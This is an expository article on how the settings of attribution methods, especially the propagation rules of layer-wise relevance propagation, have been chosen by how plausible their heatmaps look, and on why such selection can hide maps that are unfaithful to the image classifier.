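# Choosing the settings of attribution methods by how plausible their heatmaps look

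## What a heatmap claims, and why choosing it by eye weakens the claim

An attribution method is a technique for explaining one of a machine-learning model's outputs for a particular input. It gives each feature of the input a score for its contribution to that output. Much of the research concerns neural networks that classify photographs, where the features are pixels. Researchers can draw the scores over the photograph in colour to make a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. Most attribution methods have settings that no theory fixes, and researchers have often chosen the values that gave the most convincing heatmaps. But a convincing heatmap can misrepresent the model, and adjusting the settings until the heatmap looks convincing makes it harder to tell whether it does.

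### From a class score to a heatmap

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It computes a score for each class it has learned, such as "gazelle" or "husky", and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution concerns one score at a time, so in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should differ from the map for "spoon". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which compares definitions across the field, describes every such explanation as a list of K numbers, one for each input feature.

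The simplest way to get those numbers is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + b

In such a model, the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly the score depends on pixel i. A weighted sum also approximates a deep network very close to any given image, with the derivatives ∂S/∂Iᵢ at that image as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Each pixel has three, one per colour, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. For example, derivatives of 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 give a score of 0.07.

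The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly, but people often want to know how much the pixel contributed to the score overall. Suppose a "dog" score rises with the amount of visible fur and then levels off. On a very furry dog, the gradient for fur is near zero, even though the fur raised the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this levelling-off as a motive for several later methods, which try to estimate a pixel's whole contribution.

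Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they did. They entered a localisation contest using the brightest 5% of each map as a seed for outlining the object, and got a 46.4% error rate. The winner had 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had never trained their network on object positions. So gradient maps carry information about where objects are, but this result doesn't show whether the classifier relied on those same pixels.

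### Plausibility and faithfulness

Someone who offers a heatmap as an explanation claims that the bright regions mattered more to the model's output than the dark ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat heatmaps as claims of this kind. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Many papers conflate the two. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation is an approximation and will fail somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

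A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful when a model has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A faithful heatmap of this classifier would highlight the snow, while one that highlighted the animal's face would be plausible but wrong.

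They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model before seeing any explanation and three did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they looked wrong for a good wolf detector. Adjusting the method until it highlighted wolves would have removed that warning.

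Ordinary classifiers also rely on backgrounds, though less crudely. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs from nine classes with the object removed, and the networks still reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on the complete photographs needed the background to classify roughly 35% of the test images correctly. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made the network predict the background's class instead. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps partly by "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall only on the object of interest. On perhaps a third of such images, a faithful map should highlight some of the background, which this criterion would count as a fault.

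An accurate classifier probably uses the objects in its photographs to some extent, so a map that highlights the object is some evidence in the method's favour. Jacovi and Goldberg are therefore a little too strict in concluding that human judgement has no place in an evaluation of faithfulness. They argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. But the evidence from a map that highlights the object weakens quickly once somebody starts choosing among maps.

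### What there is to choose

An explanation setting is a choice that the user of an attribution method must make and that is not part of the model. Papers also use the term explanation hyperparameter. The main kinds are these:

| Setting | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Propagation rule | In layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, the formula that divides a neuron's score among its inputs |
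| Baseline | In integrated gradients, which compares the input with a reference input, what that reference is (a black image, for instance) |
| Noise level | In SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, how strong the noise is |
| Covering | In methods that hide parts of the image, the size of the parts and the colour that covers them |
| Sampling | In methods with a random step, the number of samples and the random seed |
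| Display | How scores become colours |

Even the snow example depends on one of these settings. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides segments of the image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. *LIMEtree* (2020) applied it to a photograph of a husky in snow, covering segments first with their own average colour and then with black, and got different explanations. Replacing snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the first version barely removes the feature it is supposed to test.

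Smilkov and colleagues found that display choices can greatly change the impression a map gives. One such choice is whether to keep the sign of the gradient. The gradient tends to be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on varied photographs. Handwritten digits are always white, so there the sign is informative and worth keeping. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, draw their maps both with and without the sign.

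The derivatives for each pixel's three colour channels then have to be combined into one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum absolute value, whereas *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes the sum of absolute values. A pixel with absolute derivatives of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 ranks above one with 0.09, 0 and 0 under the sum, but below it under the maximum.

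A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel scores 100 and the others at most 5, the others get no more than a twentieth of the brightness and the map looks black. The common remedy is to cap all scores at the 99th percentile. Some authors also trim the low scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the minimum to "optimize the attribution map visualization quality". *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that when each map is scaled to its own maximum, the strongest pixel gets the same shade in every map, even where the underlying magnitudes differ drastically. Its remedy is to use one scaling factor for the whole set of maps. Readers cannot always check such details. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes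 that Simonyan and colleagues did not disclose how they normalised their maps.

The most contested display choice is whether to multiply the scores by the image. An argument for doing so is that, in a weighted sum, wᵢIᵢ is exactly what pixel i adds to the total. But the multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the map, which makes it look sharper even if the scores had no edges. And if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations* rejects the practice as an artificial enhancement of the picture.

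### What selection does to the evidence

People often judge explanations by whether they match expectations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, of whom 70.6% had used attribution methods. To check whether an explanation was correct, 44.1% compared it with expert knowledge, which mostly measures plausibility, and 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it from what they expected. Unclear parameter choices were a complaint for 26.5%. The sample is small and respondents could give several answers, but it comes from the relevant population.

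Psychology has had a similar problem. By convention, psychologists accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* how far the real risk can exceed that. They ran a real experiment with 20 students and truthfully reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040. Their short report left out a third song, many other measurements, and their practice of checking the result after every ten or so participants to decide whether to continue. The analysis also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

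Simmons and colleagues named such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". These are defensible decisions in an analysis that a researcher can make after seeing results and that can change the conclusion. In their simulations, letting researchers pick between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Allowing four common freedoms together raised it to 61%. They blame ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with the wish for a result, not malice.

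The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a researcher who runs a single test but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had been different. In the version printed in American Scientist (2014), they say that this has the same effect as deliberate fishing. With heatmaps, a researcher might cap a few enormous values, take absolute values after noticing that a dark object has negative scores, and end up with one map that was never compared with another. A different photograph would have led to different choices, and quite possibly also to a map that highlights the object.

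A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a faithful method produces a map that falls on the object with probability 0.8, and an unfaithful one does so with probability 0.2. A single map that falls on the object then favours faithfulness by 4 to 1. If the researcher instead tries n settings, each an independent draw, and publishes the best-looking map, that map misses the object only if all n maps miss. It therefore falls on the object with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ for the unfaithful method and 1 − 0.2ⁿ for the faithful one.

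| Settings tried | Faithful method succeeds | Unfaithful method succeeds | Odds for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

A reader who began undecided should be 80% confident after one honest look, and about 53% confident after the best of ten.

Real settings are not independent draws, because they are applied to the same network and photograph, and neighbouring values often give nearly the same map. If all ten settings produced identical maps, the odds would stay at 4 to 1, and if they behaved like three independent settings, the odds would be about 2 to 1. Simmons and colleagues make the same point about outcome measures: the more closely two measures agree, the less choosing between them inflates the error rate. It is therefore worth measuring how much each setting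 changes the map.

The 0.8 is also an assumption, about the model more than the method. For the snow classifier, a faithful map would rarely highlight the animal, so choosing settings by eye would favour unfaithful settings over faithful ones.

Much of the damage comes from not reporting the failures. If the researcher reports that the first map missed and the second hit, the reader can work out that the odds are even (0.2 × 0.8 against 0.8 × 0.2). Two misses and then a hit make the odds 4 to 1 against the method. A reader who sees only the final map can't calculate these odds. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which studies explanations of the form "the decision would have changed if this input had been different", finds that outsiders who see only the reported explanations can rarely verify how they were selected.

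The same problem arises in work that doesn't involve heatmaps. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes many of the choices in experiments with agents as "easy to vary, consequential for results", and without principled defaults. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices in the study of circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and concluded that the evidence did not hold up under defensible changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also argues that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and that the analyst's settings therefore determine which one appears.

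### Three separate questions

The complaint that somebody tuned a heatmap by eye raises three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the researcher chose the setting by how the map looked, which is sometimes stated in the paper. The second is whether the setting changes the map, which can be tested by varying only that setting and comparing the maps. The third is whether the choice makes the map less faithful to the model. This is the hardest to answer because it requires a check on the model that does not depend on anyone's sense of what the map should show.

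The setting that makes a heatmap look best may not be the one that makes it most faithful, as the display choices show. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile because it makes maps look more coherent, and the cap can turn a black rectangle into a readable picture. It loses very little information, since the order of the other 99% of pixels stays the same. Setting a floor at the 80th percentile also makes the picture look better, but it erases every difference among the lowest-scoring 80% of pixels, where a modest reliance on the background could appear. Multiplying by the image reorders the pixels, and whether that makes the map less faithful depends on whether the map is supposed to show what each pixel added to the score or how the score would respond if the pixel changed.

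## Propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score for one class back through a neural network, giving each pixel a share of it. Researchers have proposed several propagation rules for dividing a neuron's score among its inputs, and for years they chose among these rules largely by how the heatmaps looked. One popular rule produces clean heatmaps that can be nearly identical whichever class the user selects.

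### The backward pass

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method relies on the way a neuron computes its output. A neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. The product zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ is the contribution of input i. In most image networks, the neuron then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation known as ReLU. LRP goes through these steps:

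1. Run the photograph through the network and store every neuron's output.
2. Give the output neuron for the chosen class a score equal to its output, and give the other classes a score of 0.
3. Divide each neuron's score among its inputs, using the propagation rule.
4. Add up the shares that each input receives from all the neurons it feeds. The total is that input's score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels, then add the scores of each pixel's three colours.

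The shares in step 3 should add up to the score being divided. This property, conservation, makes the total the same in every layer. If the network's output for "gazelle" is 12, the pixel scores also sum to 12, and a user can add up the scores in one region to see how much of the 12 it accounts for. In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) compare the scores to an electric current, which divides at each junction without loss. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) adds the condition that the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out.

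Conservation narrows the choice of rule very little. A neuron with a score of 1 and three inputs could conserve the score by passing down 1, 0 and 0, or 100, −50 and −49.

### Four rules and one neuron

Take a neuron with score R and contributions z₁, z₂ and so on, which add up to z. Write zᵢ⁺ for a contribution if it is positive (and 0 otherwise), zᵢ⁻ for a contribution if it is negative (and 0 otherwise), and z⁺ and z⁻ for the sums of these. The four main rules are then:

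| Rule | What input i receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | (zᵢ / z) · R |
| Epsilon | zᵢ / (z + ε · sign of z) · R |
| Alpha-beta | (α · zᵢ⁺/z⁺ − β · zᵢ⁻/z⁻) · R, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0 |
| Gamma | (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / (z + γz⁺) · R, with γ ≥ 0 |

The basic rule divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its output. In a ReLU network without biases, this gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. To see why, suppose every neuron j in some layer has a score aⱼcⱼ, where aⱼ is its output and cⱼ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the gradient is 1. An input xᵢ from the layer below then receives (xᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ from each active neuron. By the chain rule, the sum of wᵢⱼcⱼ over those neurons is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, so the scores in the layer below have the same form.

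Because of this equivalence, the basic rule has the same faults as the gradient. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) attributes the rule's overly complicated maps to gradient shattering, the noisiness of gradients in deep networks. The rule also divides by z, which can be close to 0. If the contributions are +3, +1 and −3.9, z is 0.1, and the rule turns a score of 1 into 30, 10 and −39.

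The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. With ε = 0.1, the three scores fall by half, to 15, 5 and −19.5. The rule affects neurons more when their contributions nearly cancel. It also loses some of the score, so it conserves the total only approximately.

The alpha-beta rule distributes α times a neuron's score among the positive contributions and −β times the score among the negative ones. Because α − β = 1, the shares sum to the score if the neuron has contributions of both signs. Researchers name each version after its values of α and β, so α1β0 ignores negative contributions.

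The gamma rule keeps all the contributions in one sum but enlarges the positive ones. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as the user raises γ it gradually approaches α1β0. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) use this limit in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

Now consider a neuron with a score of 1 and contributions of +3, +1 and −3:

| Rule | Input 1 (+3) | Input 2 (+1) | Input 3 (−3) | Sum |
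|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| α1β0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| α2β1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| α5β4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −4 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |

Every rule in the table except epsilon conserves the score, yet input 3 gets anything from −4 to 0. Removing that input would raise the neuron's output from 1 to 4, an effect that a score of 0 hides. The basic rule's −3 matches this change exactly. Removing either of the other two inputs would lower the output to 0, so both matter equally by this measure, but every rule, including the basic one, gives input 1 three times as much as input 2. No rule matches the effect of removal on all three inputs, and conservation does not reveal the mismatch.

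### How researchers chose a rule

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) described the early practice in a short overview, *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. They recommended α2β1 because it had produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", because it worked well for a wide range of networks, and because its negative scores could express evidence against the class. The last reason doesn't depend on appearance, but it only supports choosing some β above 0, not choosing β = 1 over β = 0.5 or β = 3.

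In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues suggest starting with α1β0 in the hidden layers because it follows from the theory of deep Taylor decomposition. They recommend switching to α2β1 if users need negative scores or if the heatmaps are "too diffuse". If neither rule gives satisfactory maps, they suggest trying a larger set of rules and selecting the best with a perturbation test, which removes features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the output falls.

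The test is a better criterion than the user's visual judgement, but it comes too late in this procedure, because a user who likes the first map never runs it. A diffuse map may also be correct. If a classifier recognises a beach from sand and water all over the photograph, a faithful map should be diffuse, and switching to α2β1 could make it less faithful by concentrating the scores.

Montavon and colleagues recommend using LRP on kinds of model where it has worked before, or training a new model of that kind, with few fully connected layers and with biases that are zero or negative. (In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below, rather than from a small patch of them as in a convolutional layer.) This is sensible advice for somebody still designing a network, but it doesn't help somebody who has to explain a network already in use, because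 an explanation of a newly trained network wouldn't apply to it.

For LRP maps with "unaesthetic features", they also suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in various directions, computing a map for each copy, shifting the maps back and averaging them. One cause they give for such features is noise in the network's first-layer filters. But those filters are part of the model, so if their noise affects the output, the averaging removes accurate information about the model from the map.

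Different networks seemed to need different rules. The tutorial reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α1β0 was "more stable" on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which calls the rules "heuristic", reports that a small ε worked well for networks that process text and a mixture of rules worked well for images. Samek and colleagues likewise conclude that no single rule suits every model and dataset. That may well be true, since networks differ in their layers and inputs, but it also means that a researcher with a new network can defend several rules and choose one after seeing the maps.

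The case for γ included more than the appearance of the heatmaps. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* states that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust explanations that are closer to Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Shapley values take a lot of computation but are clearly defined, so users can compare heatmaps with them instead of relying on expectations.

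Early papers did include quantitative tests, but these compared LRP with other methods. Samek and colleagues cite a perturbation test on ImageNet, in which perturbing the regions ranked highest by LRP made the class score fall faster than perturbing those ranked highest by sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by its squared gradient. In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier, Montavon and colleagues blacked out patches of 4 × 4 pixels in order of score. They found that LRP with the deep Taylor rules identified the important patches better than sensitivity analysis and a simpler Taylor method did.

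These results support using LRP instead of a squared gradient, but they don't support choosing α2β1 over α1β0, or either one over the gamma rule. Sensitivity analysis was also a weak baseline for this test, which removes what is already in the picture and so favours methods that identify what is there. As Samek and colleagues explain, sensitivity analysis shows which changes would make a picture more or less like a scooter, so it can highlight an empty street where a scooter could go.

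### The same map for a cat and a dog

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a serious problem with α1β0 and related rules. On VGG-16, a widely used image network, they computed α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. The maps looked the same. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, their total difference was 0.000371.

The cause lies in the multiplication of many matrices. For a given photograph, the division of scores between two neighbouring layers is a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, which lists the shares that this neuron passes down. Under α1β0, no share is negative. A layer with two upper and two lower neurons might have this matrix:

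| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To lower neuron 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Let upper neuron 1 stand for "cat" and upper neuron 2 for "dog", and suppose that several layers in a row have this same matrix. The scores then spread as follows:

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
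| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

The gap between the two starting points shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each layer, so after four layers it is 0.0081 of its original size. The two classes then share almost all of the pattern that remains.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. This matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors (this γ is unrelated to the gamma rule). Multiplying it by any vector of class scores v gives (γᵀv) · c. Because γᵀv is a single number, the choice of class can only change the brightness of the map c or reverse its sign. People usually rescale a heatmap before they look at it,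 which removes the differences in brightness.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix are arrows that point into the same quadrant and together form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes the arrows in positive amounts, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. As the multiplications continue, the cone narrows to a single line.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns of the product became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. But the simulation treated each convolution as covering a single position. In a convolutional layer, a neuron passes its score only to a small patch, and scores at distant positions take several layers to mix, so convergence across the whole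 image is slower than in fully connected layers.

To measure this in real networks, the team used 200 ImageNet photographs and two networks, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. They replaced the scores in an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set down. If the final maps depend on the upper layers, the two sets should stay different. Under nearly all the modified rules, they aligned to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The α1β0 rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in a small six-layer network.

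The team also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The converging rules scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Negative shares can prevent convergence. Suppose "cat" passes down shares of 1.2 and −0.2, and "dog" passes down −0.1 and 1.1. Both still conserve the score, but the gap between them grows by a factor of 1.3 at each layer. After four layers, the scores are 2.24 and −1.24 for "cat" and −0.62 and 1.62 for "dog".

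The negative shares have to be large enough, though, since α2β1 has some and still converged on both networks. In simulations with random matrices, Sixt and colleagues found convergence for β below about 4, so they tried α5β4. It converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisy. The noise is not surprising, because on the single neuron above, α5β4 turns a score of 1 into positive scores of 5 and negative scores of −4, and the same can happen again at every layer.

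A user choosing between these settings by eye would therefore probably reject α5β4 and keep α1β0 or α2β1, even though on VGG-16 the α5β4 map depends more on the class. That dependence doesn't prove that α5β4 is faithful, because a noisy map can depend on the class and still rank the pixels badly. But a map that stays the same for every class can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

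The basic rule did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores affect each other as they are propagated back through the network. When the team removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the treatment of negative scores is responsible for the difference.

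Sixt and colleagues suggest some reasons why the problem had attracted little notice. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation. The standard photo datasets also mostly show one kind of object per picture. If the only object is a cat, a map that highlights the cat for every class looks good when the user asks about "cat". It looks wrong only when the user also asks about "dog", and users who judge maps in the usual way have no reason to do that.

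Some maps may be useful anyway. The team gives the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where simple local features are predictive and the scans contain no competing object. LRP has also exposed at least one classifier that relied on a spurious feature. Montavon and colleagues describe a comparison of two image classifiers with similar accuracy on horses. The LRP map for a deep network followed the outline of the horse, while the map for an older kind of classifier, built on Fisher vectors, highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The second map was informative even though it was implausible. The older classifier also has a much simpler structure than VGG-16, so its scores probably had less opportunity to converge.

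### Different rules for different layers

By 2019, many users of LRP had switched from a single rule to different rules for different layers. They used the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional layers, and sometimes a "flat" rule at the input, which gives every input of a neuron the same share, whatever its contribution. Each input would get one third in the single-neuron example above. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used such a combination on images of tissue, with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

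Kohlbrenner and colleagues call this a composite strategy. They say it had become best practice through "humanly observed evidence", and they set out to test it quantitatively. They objected to using the alpha-beta rule in every layer because its maps were "visually pleasing" but highlighted the same areas for different classes. People eventually saw this problem by comparing the maps for two classes side by side.

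The composite adds settings, since the user must choose a rule for each part of the network and how far up to apply the flat rule. The map shows fine detail when only the input layer uses the flat rule, but becomes a coarse blob when the entire convolutional part does. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, earlier work had used this choice to make maps easier for investigators to read.

Their criterion was the share of all positive scores that falls inside a box that people had drawn around the object. They measured it on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which often show several kinds of object, using CaffeNet, and on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16. The table gives the average shares, with a separate column for boxes that cover at most a quarter of the picture:

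| Method | VOC, all boxes | VOC, small boxes | ImageNet, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat input layer | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| α2β1 everywhere | 0.452 | 0.205 | 0.706 |
| α1β0 everywhere | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.710 |
| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 |

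In this comparison of rules on a large number of images, the composites do best on VOC, and their advantage is largest for small objects. They also lead on both collections under the score Kohlbrenner and colleagues used for their ranking, which gives extra weight to small boxes.

But the criterion is a form of plausibility. It rewards a map for falling on the object, which is only right if the network relies on the object. The team knew this, so they covered either the object or the rest of the picture with average pixel values, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more sharply for the same covered area. This shows that the object usually matters more than the background, but not what share of the score it should get. The criterion would also penalise a faithful map whenever a network needs the background to classify an image, as Xiao and colleagues' networks often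 did. The same experiment would be better used to check, photograph by photograph, whether rules give the background more score when covering it lowers the class score more.

More worryingly, guided backpropagation comes second in the ImageNet column with 0.710, ahead of the composite with α1β0. This method passes the gradient down but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps stay identical when random numbers replace the weights of VGG-16's last layer, which distinguishes the classes. A criterion that ranks it so highly can't be measuring faithfulness very well. Each picture has only one labelled object, so a method that always highlights the most prominent object will score well.

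The choice of rule also affects conclusions about the network. Samek and colleagues used LRP to measure how much a classifier relies on context, by comparing the scores outside the box with those inside. They concluded that context matters little for aeroplanes and much more for chairs and sofas. But on VOC, α1β0 puts an average of about 60% of CaffeNet's positive scores outside the box, while the composite with α1β0 puts 46% there. Comparisons between classes may still hold under a different rule if it shifts all classes by a similar amount, but the measured overall reliance on context depends heavily on the rule. A researcher who chose a rule because it places scores inside the box can't then use those scores as independent evidence that the network ignores context.

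Sixt and colleagues also tested composites and found that they solve only part of the problem. On VGG-16, the basic rule keeps the scores for different classes distinct in the fully connected layers, but they start to converge once the alpha-beta rule takes over in the convolutional layers. The upper layers can then make whole regions brighter or darker, but they can't change which details stand out within a region. This is an improvement for a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, but it helps less if the user wants to know whether the network recognised the cat by its ears or its fur.

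On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. The network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few of these layers are enough to mix the scores from all positions.

Another proposed remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "dog" scores from the "cat" scores after four layers leaves 0.008 and −0.008, which look like a strong map once rescaled. This map depends on the class, but it comes from less than 1% of the score, the part that convergence had not yet erased. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem remains.

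### Why the maps look good

Convergence explains why a map might be the same for every class, but not why that map looks like a sensible explanation. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that it looks sensible because α1β0, guided backpropagation and similar rules make it resemble the input photograph.

In a layer with many neurons and random weights, ReLU activates the neurons whose weight vectors point roughly the same way as the input. The sum of these vectors points almost exactly along the input, because their components in other directions cancel. An ordinary gradient adds some of the vectors and subtracts others, so the direction they share largely cancels too. A rule that removes the negative terms keeps this shared direction. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with one hidden layer, enough neurons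 and random weights that favour no direction, the resulting map is approximately a copy of the input.

The evidence for deeper networks comes from a second theorem and from experiments on VGG-16. The experiments started with the ordinary gradient and replaced it with a modified rule one layer at a time, from the top down. The map looked more like the photograph as more layers used the modified rule. The resemblance was stronger in a network with random weights than in a trained one.

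This last result matters for anyone who judges maps by eye, because a map of an untrained network can show a recognisable bird just because the photograph does. In Zheng and colleagues' example, training removes the leaves and branches from the map but keeps the edges of the bird, so the map contains some information about what the network has learned to disregard. They conclude that these maps show which information from the image reaches the decision, not how much each pixel mattered. If they are right, the maps may still be useful, but they don't do what an attribution method is supposed to do.

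The account also explains why the maps can pass perturbation tests. Bright pixels in an aligned map drive many active neurons, so removing them disrupts the network's output whether or not they were evidence for the chosen class.

Zheng and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to rank-1 convergence, which they take to imply that changing the upper layers cannot alter the map. They tested this by deleting weights, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, whereas replacing the weights with random ones had left the maps largely intact.

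This is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because Sixt and colleagues had already said that upper layers can brighten or darken whole regions of VGG-16's maps when convergence is local, and deleting nearly all the inputs to a layer probably leaves many regions with almost no score to pass down. The two accounts seem compatible. Alignment has the advantage of covering guided backpropagation, which doesn't multiply non-negative matrices, while convergence explains more directly why the class has so little influence under α1β0.

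Binder and colleagues offer a third explanation for why LRP maps change little in a randomisation test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. Under the alpha-beta rule, how large the scores can get doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Multiplying all the example neuron's weights by ten leaves the α2β1 scores at 1.5, 0.5 and −1 but makes the gradient ten times larger. Binder and colleagues prove that the positive scores t layers below the output sum to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ, and that with β = 0 the total stays between 0 and 1. The corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights of every layer.

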